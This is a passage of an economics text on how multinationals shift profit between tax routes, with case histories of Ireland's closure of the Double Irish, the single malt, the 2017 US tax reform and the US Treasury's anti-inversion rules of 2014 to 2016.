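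Schindler and Schjelderup (2013), in *Transfer Pricing and Debt Shifting in Multinationals*, model a group that lends money to its own subsidiary in a high-tax country and can shift profit by two routes, making the loan larger or raising the interest rate. Their example is Formula One, whose British companies owed large debts to a group company in Jersey at about 15% interest. If using one route makes the other harder to hide, perhaps because a company with very low profits looks suspicious, the routes are substitutes, and a limit on debt may lead the group to charge a higher interest rate. If using one makes the other easier to hide, for example because the same expertise conceals both, they are complements, and the group responds to the limit by cutting back on both.

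The earlier firm can illustrate all of this if we double g to 0.5, which keeps the total it shifts below its profit. Route A costs 2 cents per dollar shifted and route B costs 5 cents. Using both adds a cost of k × (amount shifted by A) × (amount shifted by B)/P, so if k is negative, using one route makes the other cheaper.

| $ million | By A before | By B before | By B after A closes | Share of A's shifting restored |
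|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total matters (k = 0.5) | 36 | 0 | 30 | 83% |
| Each raises the other's cost (k = 0.25) | 28 | 16 | 30 | 50% |
| Separate costs (k = 0) | 36 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| Each lowers the other's cost (k = −0.1) | 43.75 | 38.75 | 30 | −20% |

The firm shifts $30 million by route B in every row, because only B's own costs matter once route A is closed. Someone who sees only that final figure can't tell whether the firm replaced most of what it lost or none of it. When the two routes' costs are separate, a perfect optimizer replaces none of the lost shifting, so a researcher who finds no rise in B might wrongly infer that the firm doesn't care.

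The available evidence leans towards debt and internal prices being substitutes. Nicolay, Nusser and Pfeiffer (2017), in *On the Interdependency of Profit Shifting Channels*, found that firms already shifting profit through debt relied more on their internal prices after countries tightened the rules on debt. After a French reform, the effect was stronger for firms with a lot of intellectual property, as one would expect if their internal prices are harder to check. Saunders-Scott (2015), in *Substitution Across Methods of Profit Shifting*, found that a limit on interest deductions went along with a 3.8% fall in earnings before interest and tax. Interest can't affect that figure directly, so she takes the fall as a sign that firms were moving profit out through internal prices instead. But the limit may instead have made investment more expensive, so that firms really did earn less. In Schindler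 and Schjelderup's own model, debt shifting encourages investment, so restricting it could have that effect.

### What it costs to set up

The models so far leave out the cost of setting up a route, such as buying legal advice or moving a patent to a subsidiary. Bilicka and colleagues treat this cost as a shared investment that lets every subsidiary in a group shift profit more cheaply. The cost differs between groups and may be lower for those that depend on patents.

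Set-up costs can lead firms to shift either all of their profit or none of it. Suppose each route costs $5 million a year to keep in place, and g is only 0.15 once the route is running. If the tax gap is 0.20 and the cheap route costs 2 cents per dollar shifted, the formula gives more than the firm's entire profit, so any firm that uses the route shifts everything and gains 10.5% of its profit before the set-up cost. A firm with $40 million of profit would gain $4.2 million, which doesn't cover the $5 million, so it shifts nothing. Firms with profits of $60 million and $100 million both shift everything.

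When the cheap route closes, the firms could still gain 7.5% of their profit by using the 5-cent route. The largest firm finds this worthwhile and continues to shift all its profit. The $60 million firm would gain only $4.5 million, which is not enough to justify paying for the route, so it stops shifting. Both firms maximize profit, but they respond differently because they differ in size. If the $60 million firm had already paid for the second route for some other purpose, it would have switched too.

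A similar pattern appears in British tax returns from the early 2000s. Bilicka and colleagues found that 42% of the British subsidiaries of foreign multinationals reported no taxable profit. Some had made losses or claimed investment allowances, but even among subsidiaries with a positive operating profit, 25% reported no taxable profit. In their revised paper, they estimate that the average cost of setting up profit shifting is 1.5% of a firm's true taxable profit, and that the shifting itself costs another 3.1%.

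Firms that shift all their profits can mislead researchers. If the difference in tax rates between countries changes only slightly, these firms may still shift everything, so their reported profit doesn't move. A larger change may make them suddenly report taxable profit again, which studies miss if they exclude firms reporting zero. Bilicka, Devereux and Güçeri estimate in *Balancing profit shifting and investment* that a one-percentage-point rise in the tax rate cuts reported profits by 2.4%, but by 1.3% when they include only firms with positive taxable income.

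Researchers estimate the costs in these models by finding the values that make the simulated choices of value-maximizing firms resemble the real tax returns. A firm that overlooks a cheap route is therefore hard to distinguish from one for which the route is expensive. To tell them apart, researchers need outside evidence about the costs, such as what advisers charge or what similar firms paid for the same arrangement.

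## Case histories: the end of the Double Irish and the 2017 US tax reform

In October 2014 Ireland announced that it would close the Double Irish, a tax structure that American technology and drug companies had used for years to book foreign profits in places like Bermuda. Leaked letters, company registers and annual reports have since shown what several of these companies and their advisers did next.

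### How the Double Irish worked

The Double Irish relied on Ireland and the United States defining a company's residence differently. Irish law could treat a company as resident wherever its directors managed it, while American law based residence only on where it was incorporated. A company incorporated in Ireland and run from Bermuda was therefore resident in Bermuda for Irish tax purposes and in Ireland for American tax purposes.

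Suppose an American software group earns $100 million a year from customers outside the United States.

1. The parent transfers the foreign rights to its software to Company A, which is incorporated in Ireland but managed from Bermuda, where there is no corporate tax.
2. Company A licenses the rights to Company B, an ordinary Irish company with offices and staff, which sells the software abroad.
3. Company B pays $95 million of its profit to Company A as a royalty. Ireland taxes the remaining $5 million at 12.5%, which comes to about $0.6 million.
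4. Company A pays no tax on the $95 million in either Ireland or Bermuda.
5. The United States would tax that profit at 35%, but only once Company A pays it to the parent as a dividend. Company A keeps the money, and the tax can wait indefinitely.

The last step required a way around Subpart F, American anti-avoidance rules that immediately taxed some passive foreign income, including royalties between related companies. From 1997 a group could tick a box on a form to have the American authorities treat Company B as part of Company A. Since a company can't pay a royalty to itself, the payment no longer existed for American tax purposes, leaving only an Irish company selling software. *'Impossible' structures* (2017), a report by Christian Aid, an anti-poverty charity that campaigns on tax, describes this arrangement in detail.

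Ireland could also withhold tax on some royalties paid directly to Bermuda, but not on those paid to another EU country. Many groups therefore had Company B pay a Dutch company, which passed the money on to Company A. Advisers called this extra link the Dutch sandwich.

By the end of 2017 American companies had accumulated more than $1 trillion offshore this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google to end use of 'double Irish'*.

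### A closure with an exception

Michael Noonan, Ireland's finance minister, announced the end of the Double Irish on 14 October 2014. He told the Oireachtas (2014), the Irish parliament, that being associated with the scheme was damaging Ireland's reputation. He also said he did not claim the change would end international tax planning. Under the new section on *Company residence* in the Irish Statute Book, any company incorporated in Ireland is resident there for tax. This applied to new companies from 1 January 2015. Existing companies had until 31 December 2020, or until they changed both owners and business, if that came first.

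Companies had asked for the long delay. That July the president of the Tax Executives Institute, an association of company tax managers, had urged Noonan to allow "a substantial transition period". She was also head of tax at Allergan, the maker of Botox, which had a Double Irish. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported this in *Leaked Documents Expose Secret Tale of Apple's Offshore Island Hop*, which draws on files from an offshore law firm. Groups also had eleven weeks in which they could still set up a new Double Irish and keep it until 2020. The law firm DLA Piper drew up a hurried schedule for CitiXsys, a New York software supplier, and expected an effective tax rate of 5% to 7%.

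The new section allowed a replacement structure because it exempts any company that a tax treaty treats as resident elsewhere. Ireland's treaty with Malta treated a company as resident in the country where its managers ran it. A group could therefore incorporate Company A in Ireland as before and hold its board meetings in Malta, which did not tax royalties from patents, trademarks or copyrights. The replacement, which Christian Aid called the "single malt", was simpler than the original because the money no longer needed to pass through the Netherlands. An American advisory firm described it in October 2014, the month of Noonan's announcement.

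Christian Aid searched the Irish and Maltese company registers and found at least four multinationals, including Microsoft, that had set up a single malt by 2017. An American firm told the charity that some clients had used Malta, though too few to call the structure prevalent. *Ireland's 'single malt' still aiding tax avoidance*, in The Irish Times, reports that Teleflex, a medical device maker, switched from a Double Irish to a single malt.

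In the earlier model's terms, the simpler route through Malta was probably the second-cheapest, so companies had no reason to use it while Bermuda was available. Malta's exemption for royalties dated only from 2010, and a country with no corporate tax, such as Bermuda, offers more certainty than one with a special exemption that it may have to withdraw.

Ireland then had to close the second route. In 2017 it signed up to a change that would have replaced the management test in many of its treaties, but Malta opted out. The following year the two tax authorities reached a broader agreement to read their treaty as not intended to enable a single malt, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Donohoe welcomes agreement between Revenue Commissioners & Maltese tax authority*. Paschal Donohoe, by then finance minister, told the broadcaster RTÉ that he expected the loophole to close by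 the autumn of 2019.

If Yudkowsky is right about the letter and the spirit of rules, a test of purpose should be the hardest kind of rule to sidestep. Yet Hubert (2022), in a series for the Irish business publication The Currency, reported that Microchip, Tencent and Lufthansa were still cutting their tax by combining Ireland and Malta, where they paid around 5% on the income. That is more than zero, so the agreement may have made the Maltese route more expensive without closing it.

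### Buying a patent from a sister company

Companies could also bring their patents into Ireland. From 2009, an Irish company that bought intellectual property could deduct the price from the income the property earned, even if the seller was in the same group. These deductions, called capital allowances, could cover at most 80% of that income in any year. Noonan raised the cap to 100% from 2015.

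Suppose an Irish company buys a patent from its Bermudian sister company for $1 billion and deducts $100 million a year for ten years. The patent earns it $100 million a year. If it can deduct up to 100% of that income, its taxable profit is zero. If the cap is 80%, it pays 12.5% tax on $20 million, or $2.5 million, and carries the unused deductions forward. The group has spent nothing on the purchase, and Bermuda doesn't tax the seller's gain.

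The government had forecast that the higher cap would cost about €27 million a year. Claims for intangible assets then rose by 989% between 2014 and 2015. Companies moved about €250 billion of intangible assets to Ireland in the first quarter of 2015, and Christian Aid estimates that the assets moved there over the whole year could save companies as much as €3.3 billion over several years. Ireland's recorded output for 2015 rose by 26%, which the economist Paul Krugman called "leprechaun economics".

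Officials have described the link between the closure and the allowance differently. In December 2014 Noonan told the Oireachtas that he had "balanced" the closure with "competitive enhancements". In the Oireachtas' *Tax Code* (2018), a deputy asked his successor, Donohoe, whether Noonan had raised the cap because of the end of the Double Irish. Donohoe replied that the aim had been to match other countries and attract companies that develop intellectual property. Donohoe had restored the 80% cap for purchases from 11 October 2017. He told the Oireachtas (2017) that this was "essentially a timing matter", because companies can use the unused deductions later, but he expected it to raise €150 million in the next year.

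The allowance complicates any estimate of the share restored. Companies had to sell their patents to an Irish subsidiary to get it, so they did adapt, but they didn't have to search for the new route because the Irish government had advertised it.

### Apple looks for an island

Apple's case is the best documented, and it began a year before the others. In May 2013 a US Senate subcommittee reported that three of Apple's Irish subsidiaries were not tax resident in any country. Ireland did not count them as residents because Apple managed them from California, and the United States did not because they were incorporated in Ireland. That October, Noonan announced that companies incorporated in Ireland would have to be tax resident somewhere.

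In March 2014, Apple's lawyers, Baker McKenzie, sent the offshore law firm Appleby a questionnaire that is among the leaked files. It had 14 questions about each of six places: the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Bermuda, the Isle of Man, Guernsey and Jersey. The lawyers asked whether an Irish company could carry on management there without paying tax, and whether an opposition party might replace the government. The questionnaire is better evidence of a goal than any tax figure, because it shows options being compared by their likely results. But Apple's lawyers wrote it, and the files don't show who at Apple had asked for what.

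In December 2014 Apple Sales International and Apple Operations International became resident in Jersey, and the third company, Apple Operations Europe, became resident in Ireland. Apple Sales International had earned more than $120 billion over the previous five years. Apple made these changes just before the rule took effect on 1 January 2015. Because the two companies resident in Jersey already existed, the transition period for the Double Irish covered them too.

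It is less certain what Apple did with its intellectual property. Two American tax law professors, Richard Harvey and Stephen Shay, told ICIJ that Apple had probably transferred its rights to an Irish company to claim the capital allowances. The timing of the €250 billion is consistent with this, but Apple declined to say what it had done.

Apple also said that its payments to Ireland had increased significantly, to $1.5 billion over 2014, 2015 and 2016. In The Irish Times' *Apple made key subsidiary Irish-resident for tax reasons in 2014*, Colm Keena saw no appreciable increase, noting that Apple had already paid $400 million in 2014, before the third company became Irish. That leaves an average of about $550 million for each of the next two years, which is over a third more than in 2014 but still very small compared with the sums that had passed through the Irish companies. Apple seems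 to have recovered nearly all of what the new rule would have taken, but outsiders cannot calculate the share without its Irish profit figures.

Apple could not reduce its tax for past years by reorganizing, because that would not change where it had been resident in those years. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Apple to pay €13 billion in Irish back taxes for 2003 to 2014, and the EU's top court upheld the order in 2024.

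### The American reform

During the transition period, Congress passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, which cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and ended deferral. Companies that had deferred tax on profits accumulated abroad paid a one-off tax on them of no more than 15.5%, less than half the old rate. *New Laws Meant to Close Down Tax Havens and Shut Loopholes* (Sherman, 2020) reports that this came to about $7 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

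Two further provisions matter for intellectual property:

- Global intangible low-taxed income, or GILTI, is a minimum tax on the profits of foreign subsidiaries above a 10% return on their buildings and equipment. The rate was 10.5% from 2018, less a credit for 80% of the foreign tax paid.
- Foreign-derived intangible income, or FDII, is profit that an American company earns from foreign customers with intangible assets it holds at home. The rate was 13.125%.

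In 2025 Congress renamed GILTI and FDII and changed their terms, starting in 2026. GILTI became net controlled foreign corporation (CFC) tested income, with a rate of 12.6% and a credit for 90% of foreign tax. FDII became foreign-derived deduction eligible income, with a rate of about 14%. Congress also removed the allowance for a return on buildings and equipment from both.

The table shows the effect on the old choice of location by giving the tax on $100 million of profit from software sold outside the United States. The figures are for a group that owns no foreign buildings or equipment, pays nothing to advisers and would owe 12.5% in Ireland without allowances.

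| Where the group books the profit | Tax until 2017, $ million | Tax from 2018 to 2023, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, by the Double Irish | 0 | 10.5 |
| Malta, by the single malt | 0 | 10.5 |
| Ireland, with allowances covering all of it | 0 | 10.5 |
| Ireland, with allowances covering 80% | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| Ireland, without allowances | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| United States | 35 | 13.1 |

The zeros in the first column exclude US tax that the group had deferred. The second column stops at 2023 because Ireland then began to apply the global minimum tax to large groups.

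Under the old rules, a company that lost the Double Irish and did nothing would have paid $12.5 million a year in tax. Allowances covering 80% of its profit would have recovered 80% of that loss, or $10 million a year. Under the rules from 2018, the same allowances would still recover 80% of the loss, but that is only $2 million a year, because the US Treasury collects most of the tax that Ireland does not. Congress had narrowed the tax gap, as in the earlier model, so a group that pursued low tax just as keenly as before would have much less reason to move.

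The difference between tax at home and abroad stayed large in two situations. A company can't use FDII for income from sales to Americans, so it would pay 21% on that income at home and perhaps half that abroad. Congress also let companies average their foreign taxes across countries when calculating their GILTI tax, so a company that paid high taxes in Germany could use the spare credits against the tax on its profits in Bermuda.

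### Google, Facebook and the firms that stayed put

Google had used its Double Irish since 2004, according to TaxWatch's *The hangover after the double Irish* (2020). Alphabet's annual report for 2019 disclosed that from December 31, 2019, the company would license its intellectual property from the United States instead of Bermuda. This was a year before the Irish deadline, but the tax lawyer Edward Kleinbard told the Los Angeles Times that most companies had already replaced the Double Irish with something that had the same benefits.

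*Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman, 2025) is the fullest study of the combined effect of such moves. It uses national accounts, government surveys, company accounts and country-by-country tax reports. In all four sources, the share of American companies' profits booked abroad fell by 1 to 5 percentage points between 2017 and 2020.

They then looked for the companies behind the fall. Of 219 listed firms with steady profits and revenue above $10 billion in at least one year, 23 had a lasting drop of more than 20 points in their foreign share. They read the annual reports of those firms and tied six of the drops to moving intellectual property home: Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Qualcomm and Nike. Six more were doubtful, and the other eleven had unrelated causes, such as Walmart's loss on selling a foreign subsidiary. (The mining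 company Newmont is in both of the last two groups, so there were really 22 firms.)

Four of the six companies, Alphabet, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Nike, mentioned a transfer or restructuring of intellectual property in their reports. For Facebook and Cisco, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues inferred it from domestic profits rising almost exactly as foreign profits fell. The foreign share of Facebook's profits dropped by 43 percentage points and Alphabet's by 36. Without the changes, the six would have booked about $61 billion more profit abroad in 2020, enough to raise the foreign share for all American companies by 2.8 points. These six companies therefore account for most of the national change.

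Havens still received about half of the profits that stayed abroad, as in 2015. Ireland and Singapore gained about as much as the Cayman Islands lost. Havens' share of all American corporate profit, at home and abroad, fell only from 15% to 13%.

In three of the four statistical models, profits appear to have become more sensitive to very low tax rates after the reform. This would fit the incentive to average taxes across countries, but the estimates are imprecise. In the model that treats havens separately, the extra sensitivity in havens rose from 2.7 to 3.9 (standard errors 1.0 and 1.6), so the rise could easily be due to chance.

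*The End of the Double Irish*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model study by Boller, Luo and Sun, reports that royalties paid from Ireland to the United States grew from a negligible amount to over €114 billion in 2024. The Irish sales company still pays out most of its profit in royalties, much as in the Double Irish, but more of the money now goes to an American parent.

They also examined the tax notes of 30 large American companies that the press had linked to Ireland. Between 2021 and 2023, FDII accounted for 31% of the gap between the 21% rate and what these companies actually paid, and for 42% in 2023 alone. The industries differed a great deal:

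| Share of the gap explained, 2021 to 2023 | Technology | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|
| FDII | 38% | 12% |
| Low tax rates on foreign income | 44% | 78% |

Drug companies have recently reported around 90% of their earnings abroad, a larger share than technology companies, although the two industries sell similar shares of their products there. Boller and colleagues suggest that one reason is that drug companies own more factories abroad, which reduced their GILTI until 2025. I expect sales to American customers matter at least as much, because FDII doesn't cover the profits on them. Technology companies also differ from one another. Apple and Microsoft, for example, have reported no significant FDII deductions.

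### How fast, and how fully

Advisers had a replacement for the Double Irish within weeks of Noonan's announcement, and Apple had its new arrangement in place before the rule it faced took effect. Google took five years, but we can infer little from the delay, because its old structure remained lawful until the end of 2020 and moving sooner would have brought no Irish saving. Microsoft restructured twice in that period, setting up a single malt structure in 2017 and then, citing the American reform, moving intellectual property to the United States and Ireland in 2019.

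Companies that used the single malt or the full allowances before 2018 recovered nearly all of their Irish tax savings. The recovery has been less complete since. The total tax on foreign profits now has a floor, and Ireland collects much more than it used to. Companies paid Ireland €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, excluding money from the EU court ruling, and foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of it, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026) from Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Some of the increase comes from growing profits, so it doesn't measure how much of their savings companies failed to recover.

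Dates alone are not enough to separate the effects of the two reforms. Boller and colleagues found that Irish trade figures barely changed straight after the American law but changed a great deal once the Double Irish had ended. This suggests that the Irish deadline determined when companies moved and the American law influenced where they went. Similarly, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues think Alphabet would probably have left Bermuda even without the American law. Testing this explanation would require similar companies that faced only one of the two changes.

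The case histories also overrepresent companies that found another route. ICIJ had the files of a firm that sells offshore structures, and Christian Aid searched the registers for companies resident in Malta. A company that let its Bermuda arrangement lapse and paid the ordinary Irish rate would not have appeared in either source.

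## Case histories: corporate inversions and the US Treasury's rules, 2014 to 2016

While some American groups were replacing the Double Irish, others tried to stop being American for tax purposes. In a corporate inversion, a US company merges with a foreign company, usually a smaller one, under a foreign parent. Shareholders of the US company still own most of the combined group, and its managers often stay where they were. The US Treasury tightened the rules on these mergers in September 2014, November 2015 and April 2016. By 2017 large tax-driven inversions had nearly stopped, so the Treasury's rules were much more effective than Ireland's rules against the Double Irish.

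### What a company gained

Until 2018 an American parent eventually owed US tax on its foreign profits, whereas a foreign parent generally owed it only on what the group earned in the United States. Levine (2022), in *The U.S. Anti-Inversion Regime*, lists three main tax benefits of switching:

- The group could escape US tax on future foreign profits.
- It could spend profits that it already held abroad. A foreign subsidiary lent the money straight to the new parent, which could pay it out to shareholders. Tax lawyers called this a hopscotch loan because the money jumped over the US company, which would have owed tax on it.
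- It could deduct more interest in the United States. Suppose an Irish parent lends its US subsidiary $1 billion at 5%. The subsidiary deducts $50 million of interest a year and saves $17.5 million at the old 35% rate. If Ireland taxes the interest at 12.5%, the group keeps $11.25 million of that.

The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) compares the accounts of 26 companies before and after they inverted. On average, their worldwide tax fell from 29% of earnings to 18%, though seven owed more than they would have at their old rate. In an earlier sample, tax rates also fell at companies that didn't invert, but only about a third as much. The average excludes companies that made losses, most of which were small.

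### The 60% and 80% thresholds

Since 2004 the tax treatment has depended on how much of the combined group the US company's old shareholders own. Suppose a US company worth $60 billion merges with a foreign one by exchanging shares:

| Value of the foreign company | Old US shareholders own | Treatment of the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 86% | American, so the inversion achieves nothing |
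| $20 billion | 75% | Foreign, with some penalties |
| $45 billion | 57% | Foreign, with no penalties |

The penalties apply from 60% up to 80%. A company in that range can't use past losses or foreign tax credits to reduce the tax on assets it transfers to the new parent, and its directors pay an extra tax on their shares and options. Economists and journalists usually call anything above 50% an inversion, including mergers below the 60% threshold for penalties.

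### From Bermuda to real mergers

Before 2004 a US company could invert without a merger partner. It set up a subsidiary in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands and made it the parent, which was called a naked inversion. Congress ended this with the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which applied retroactively to deals made after 4 March 2003. Companies had expected the law, and the number of inversions dropped in 2003. But new ones began in 2005, and *Corporate Inversions and the Cost of Equity* (Zhou 2018) found that most inversions after the law were mergers, whereas most earlier ones had been naked.

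The act also spared companies with substantial business activity in the new country, without defining "substantial". Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, a report for Congress, trace what happened next. The Treasury at one point accepted 10% of a group's activity, and the insurance broker Aon and the oil drillers Ensco and Rowan moved to Britain under this exception. In 2012 the Treasury raised the figure to 25%, which closed the exception to nearly everyone. (Cardtronics, a cash machine operator, still managed to use it in 2016.)

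Companies that wanted to invert now mostly had to merge. Some were already doing so. In May 2012 Eaton, an electrical equipment maker, announced that it would buy Cooper Industries and move to Ireland, and expected $165 million of tax benefits in 2016. Cooper had itself left the United States through a naked inversion.

Inverting through a merger saved companies less tax than inverting through a Bermuda subsidiary. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that inversions cut a company's tax rate by an average of 15 percentage points before 2004 and 6 points afterwards. By that measure, companies recovered about 40% of the savings that the law had taken away. The comparison is rough because the companies in the two periods differed, and the later ones may have already cut their US tax in other ways, which would have left less for an inversion to save.

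### September 2014: the cash abroad

In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies announced that they were considering inversions. Their combined assets of about $300 billion exceeded those of all 48 companies that had inverted between 1994 and 2013. Over half of those assets belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which wanted to merge with Britain's AstraZeneca.

The Treasury's notice of 22 September 2014 taxed hopscotch loans as if the US company had received the money. It also stopped companies from adjusting their size to get the US owners' stake under 80%. In the first row of the table, the US company could have paid its shareholders a $21 billion dividend just before the merger, cutting its value to $39 billion and its owners' stake to just under 80%. Under the notice, the Treasury ignored such dividends, as well as a foreign partner's cash and other passive assets if they made up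 most of its value. The ownership rules covered every merger that closed from that day on, even if the companies had already signed the contract.

Companies responded differently. AbbVie, an American drug company, gave up its $54 billion purchase of Shire. Burger King completed its merger with the Canadian coffee chain Tim Hortons in December 2014. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, dropped its plan to pay for Ireland's Covidien with foreign earnings but still closed the deal in January 2015. Its choice shows that it thought the future benefits, together with any business reasons, were worth the price even without using its cash abroad.

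Only four of the ten deals closed. The notice could have caused at most four of the six cancellations, because the other two came before it. Pfizer and AstraZeneca failed to agree on terms in the spring, and Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, decided in August to keep its American residence. Its chief executive mentioned public and political pressure.

Companies proposed at least 14 new inversions between the notice and January 2017, and completed 11 of them by the end of 2016. The Congressional Budget Office's figures imply that companies completed seven inversions in 2012, four in 2014, seven in 2015 and at least six in 2016. The notice hardly reduced the number of inversions, but it did reduce their size, since many of the largest companies in the 2014 wave dropped out.

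### November 2015: the third country

Some merging companies had been placing the new parent in a country where neither of them was resident. In its second notice, in November 2015, the Treasury made this harder by not counting the shares issued to the foreign partner's owners in such cases, which raised the percentage of the new parent counted as owned by the US company's former shareholders.

CF Industries, an American fertilizer company, had planned to merge with OCI of the Netherlands under a parent resident in Britain. Shortly after the notice, CF said the parent would be resident in the Netherlands instead. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, since CF changed only the feature that the notice penalized. The companies called off the merger after the Treasury's next round of rules.

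Other companies tried to keep their shareholders' stake in the merged company below 60%, where the restrictions didn't apply. In the largest such deal, Pfizer agreed in the same month as the notice to a $160 billion merger with Allergan, an Irish company. Pfizer's shareholders would own 56% of the combined company.

Allergan was big enough for this because it had absorbed several American companies. It began as Actavis, an American drug maker that inverted in 2013 by buying Ireland's Warner Chilcott. Actavis then merged with Forest Laboratories, bought Allergan, the maker of Botox, and took its name. Each purchase made it a larger foreign partner for the next American company that wanted to invert.

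### April 2016: recent purchases stop counting

On 4 April 2016 the Treasury issued regulations that disregarded any part of a foreign company's value that came from issuing shares to buy American companies in the previous three years. If the $45 billion partner in the table had gained $25 billion of its value that way, it would count as a $20 billion company, and the old US shareholders' stake would count as 75% instead of 57%.

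Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, estimated that the rule raised the share of the merged company that Pfizer's shareholders would be treated as owning from 56% to about 70%. That implies that the Treasury would have disregarded nearly half of Allergan's value. Pfizer called off the merger two days after the Treasury announced the rule.

The merger agreement set termination fees of up to $3.5 billion, but it let either side leave cheaply after an adverse change in tax law, so Pfizer owed only $150 million for Allergan's expenses. The Pacific Research Institute's *Who's Afraid of Anti-Inversion Rules?* describes this clause. The clause is good evidence of what Pfizer wanted, because the companies wrote it before the rule existed. In the same article, tax law professor Bret Wells plausibly suggested that Pfizer may have agreed to a price that included the tax savings and no longer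 made sense without them. He expected Pfizer to return with a different offer.

Several other mergers went ahead. Johnson Controls reviewed its tax planning and kept its forecast of $650 million in combined operational and tax savings over the three years after its merger with Tyco. Waste Connections, whose shareholders would own 70% of the merged company after the move to Canada, estimated that the proposed lending rules would cost it less than 3% of its first year's cash flow.

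The crane maker Terex came closest to a test of whether firms pursue goals or follow habits, in which the benefit of an arrangement disappears but the arrangement stays lawful. On 27 April, Terex said it would still merge with Finland's Konecranes, although the new regulations had removed nearly all the tax savings. Within a month the companies replaced the merger with a smaller deal, in which Konecranes bought part of Terex and Terex received a 25% stake in Konecranes in return. The full merger seems to have depended on the tax savings, while the smaller deal presumably made sense without them.

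### What investors expected

The Treasury's announcements moved share prices, which suggests that investors did not expect companies to find another route easily. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Tax inversion target companies hit by U.S. crackdown*, reported that shares in companies American groups were planning to buy fell the day after the first notice. Marino, in *Firm value effects of treasury regulations*, studied shareholders' reactions more systematically and found that share prices fell when the Treasury signalled tighter rules and rose when courts overturned them. The companies most likely to invert reacted most, and the reaction to the initial notice was stronger than the reaction to the later regulations.

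Sunga (2016), in an undergraduate thesis, found instead that foreign takeover targets reacted significantly only to the 2016 rules. The two studies may disagree because they cover different companies. Neither shows an inversion's eventual value to shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How U.S. Tax Inversions Affect Shareholder Wealth* (2019) summarizes research in which inverting companies' shares rose at first but lost value in the long run. The researchers attribute part of the decline to managers serving their own interests, so a low tax bill may not always have been the owners' goal.

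### Foreign buyers and loans within the group

A foreign company can also buy the American one, which has much the same tax effect, but the American shareholders lose control. Foreign companies bought three of the six American companies that had cancelled inversions in 2014. Auxilium, an American drug company, dropped a merger with Canada's QLT and then sold itself to Endo, which had already inverted. International Business Times' *Tax Inversion Restrictions Trigger Foreign Takeovers* reports that after the 2014 notice the biggest foreign buyers came from low-tax countries, with $26 billion of deals from Canada and $22 billion from Ireland.

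Pfizer's chief executive predicted that the 2016 rules would lead to more foreign takeovers of American companies. But according to Marples and Gravelle, foreign acquisitions of American businesses fell by 15% in 2016 and by 32% in 2017. Acquisitions from Ireland fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $7 billion in 2017. These figures include inversions, so the totals would have stayed about level if ordinary takeovers had fully replaced them. Some companies did switch to being bought, but if the merger market was otherwise steady, these takeovers made up for only part of the drop in inversions.

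In April 2016 the Treasury also proposed treating some loans from a foreign parent to its US subsidiary as shares, so that the subsidiary could no longer deduct the interest. The proposal mainly covered loans that financed no new investment, such as an IOU that a subsidiary gives its parent as a dividend. After companies objected, the Treasury exempted short-term loans and shared cash pools in the final version that October. The rules reduced what a company could gain after inverting, and they also applied to foreign-owned groups that had never been American.

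### Why this block held

When the 2016 rules came out, Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, said that if you set enough smart tax lawyers on complicated rules, "they're going to find a way to arbitrage them". They had done so after the rules of 2004, 2012 and 2014. The change in 2016 was probably due partly to the Treasury's speed. A large merger is public and takes months to close, so the Treasury could study a deal and write a rule that applied to it before it closed. By contrast, a company can move a patent to another subsidiary without announcing it, and Ireland gave existing tax structures six years to wind down.

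The remaining routes were also difficult. A company that wanted to stay below 60% needed a foreign partner more than two-thirds its size, not counting the partner's recent American acquisitions. Few such partners exist for a company as big as Pfizer, and merging with one means sharing control. Smaller companies had more choice, which fits the fact that small deals continued while the largest ones stopped.

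The main rival to the Treasury's rules as an explanation is the 2017 tax reform, which removed much of the payoff from inverting. CFO Brew's *In 2013 the Treasury took a bold step to crack down* (2025) calls it the "real nail in the coffin". But the lower tax rate took effect only in 2018, when foreign acquisitions had already been falling for two years. The drop in 2016 is better evidence for the Treasury's rules than the drop in 2017, because by 2017 some companies were waiting to see what Congress would do. Pfizer's chief executive said that summer that big deals were on hold for that reason.

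A court also struck down the rule that had stopped Pfizer. In June 2017, Davis and Denault thought it perhaps the most controversial of the new regulations. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had sued, and that September a federal judge in Texas held that the Treasury should have let the public comment before the rule took effect, but he rejected the argument that the Treasury had no power to make it. The merger had been called off nearly 18 months earlier, and in July 2018 the Treasury reissued the rule in final form with minor changes. Pfizer could have closed the merger and then challenged the rule, but it would have had to wait for an audit and win in court, with its tax bill uncertain throughout.

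The 60% and 80% thresholds still apply in 2026. The Obama and Biden administrations each proposed replacing them with a single 50% threshold, but Congress did not adopt it. Until December 2027, the 2017 reform also deters inversions by making companies that invert pay the old 35% rate on foreign profits they accumulated before 2018. Accounting Today's *IRS to propose rules to ease corporate moves to US* covers a 2025 notice in which the Treasury announced plans for rules to make it easier for companies listed abroad to become American.

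American companies have kept booking profits abroad without changing their nationality. Setser and Weilandt (2026) calculate in *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland* that foreign multinationals, most of them American, booked just under $300 billion of profit in Ireland last year. Microsoft, whose parent company is still American, booked more than 80% of its international profit in Ireland in its 2026 financial year and paid more tax there than in the United States.

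## Tax reforms that hit some firms and not others

Economists couldn't use dates alone to separate the effects of the Irish and Treasury rules from those of the 2017 American tax reform, so they compare firms that a rule affected with similar firms that it didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected firms from the change in the affected firms.

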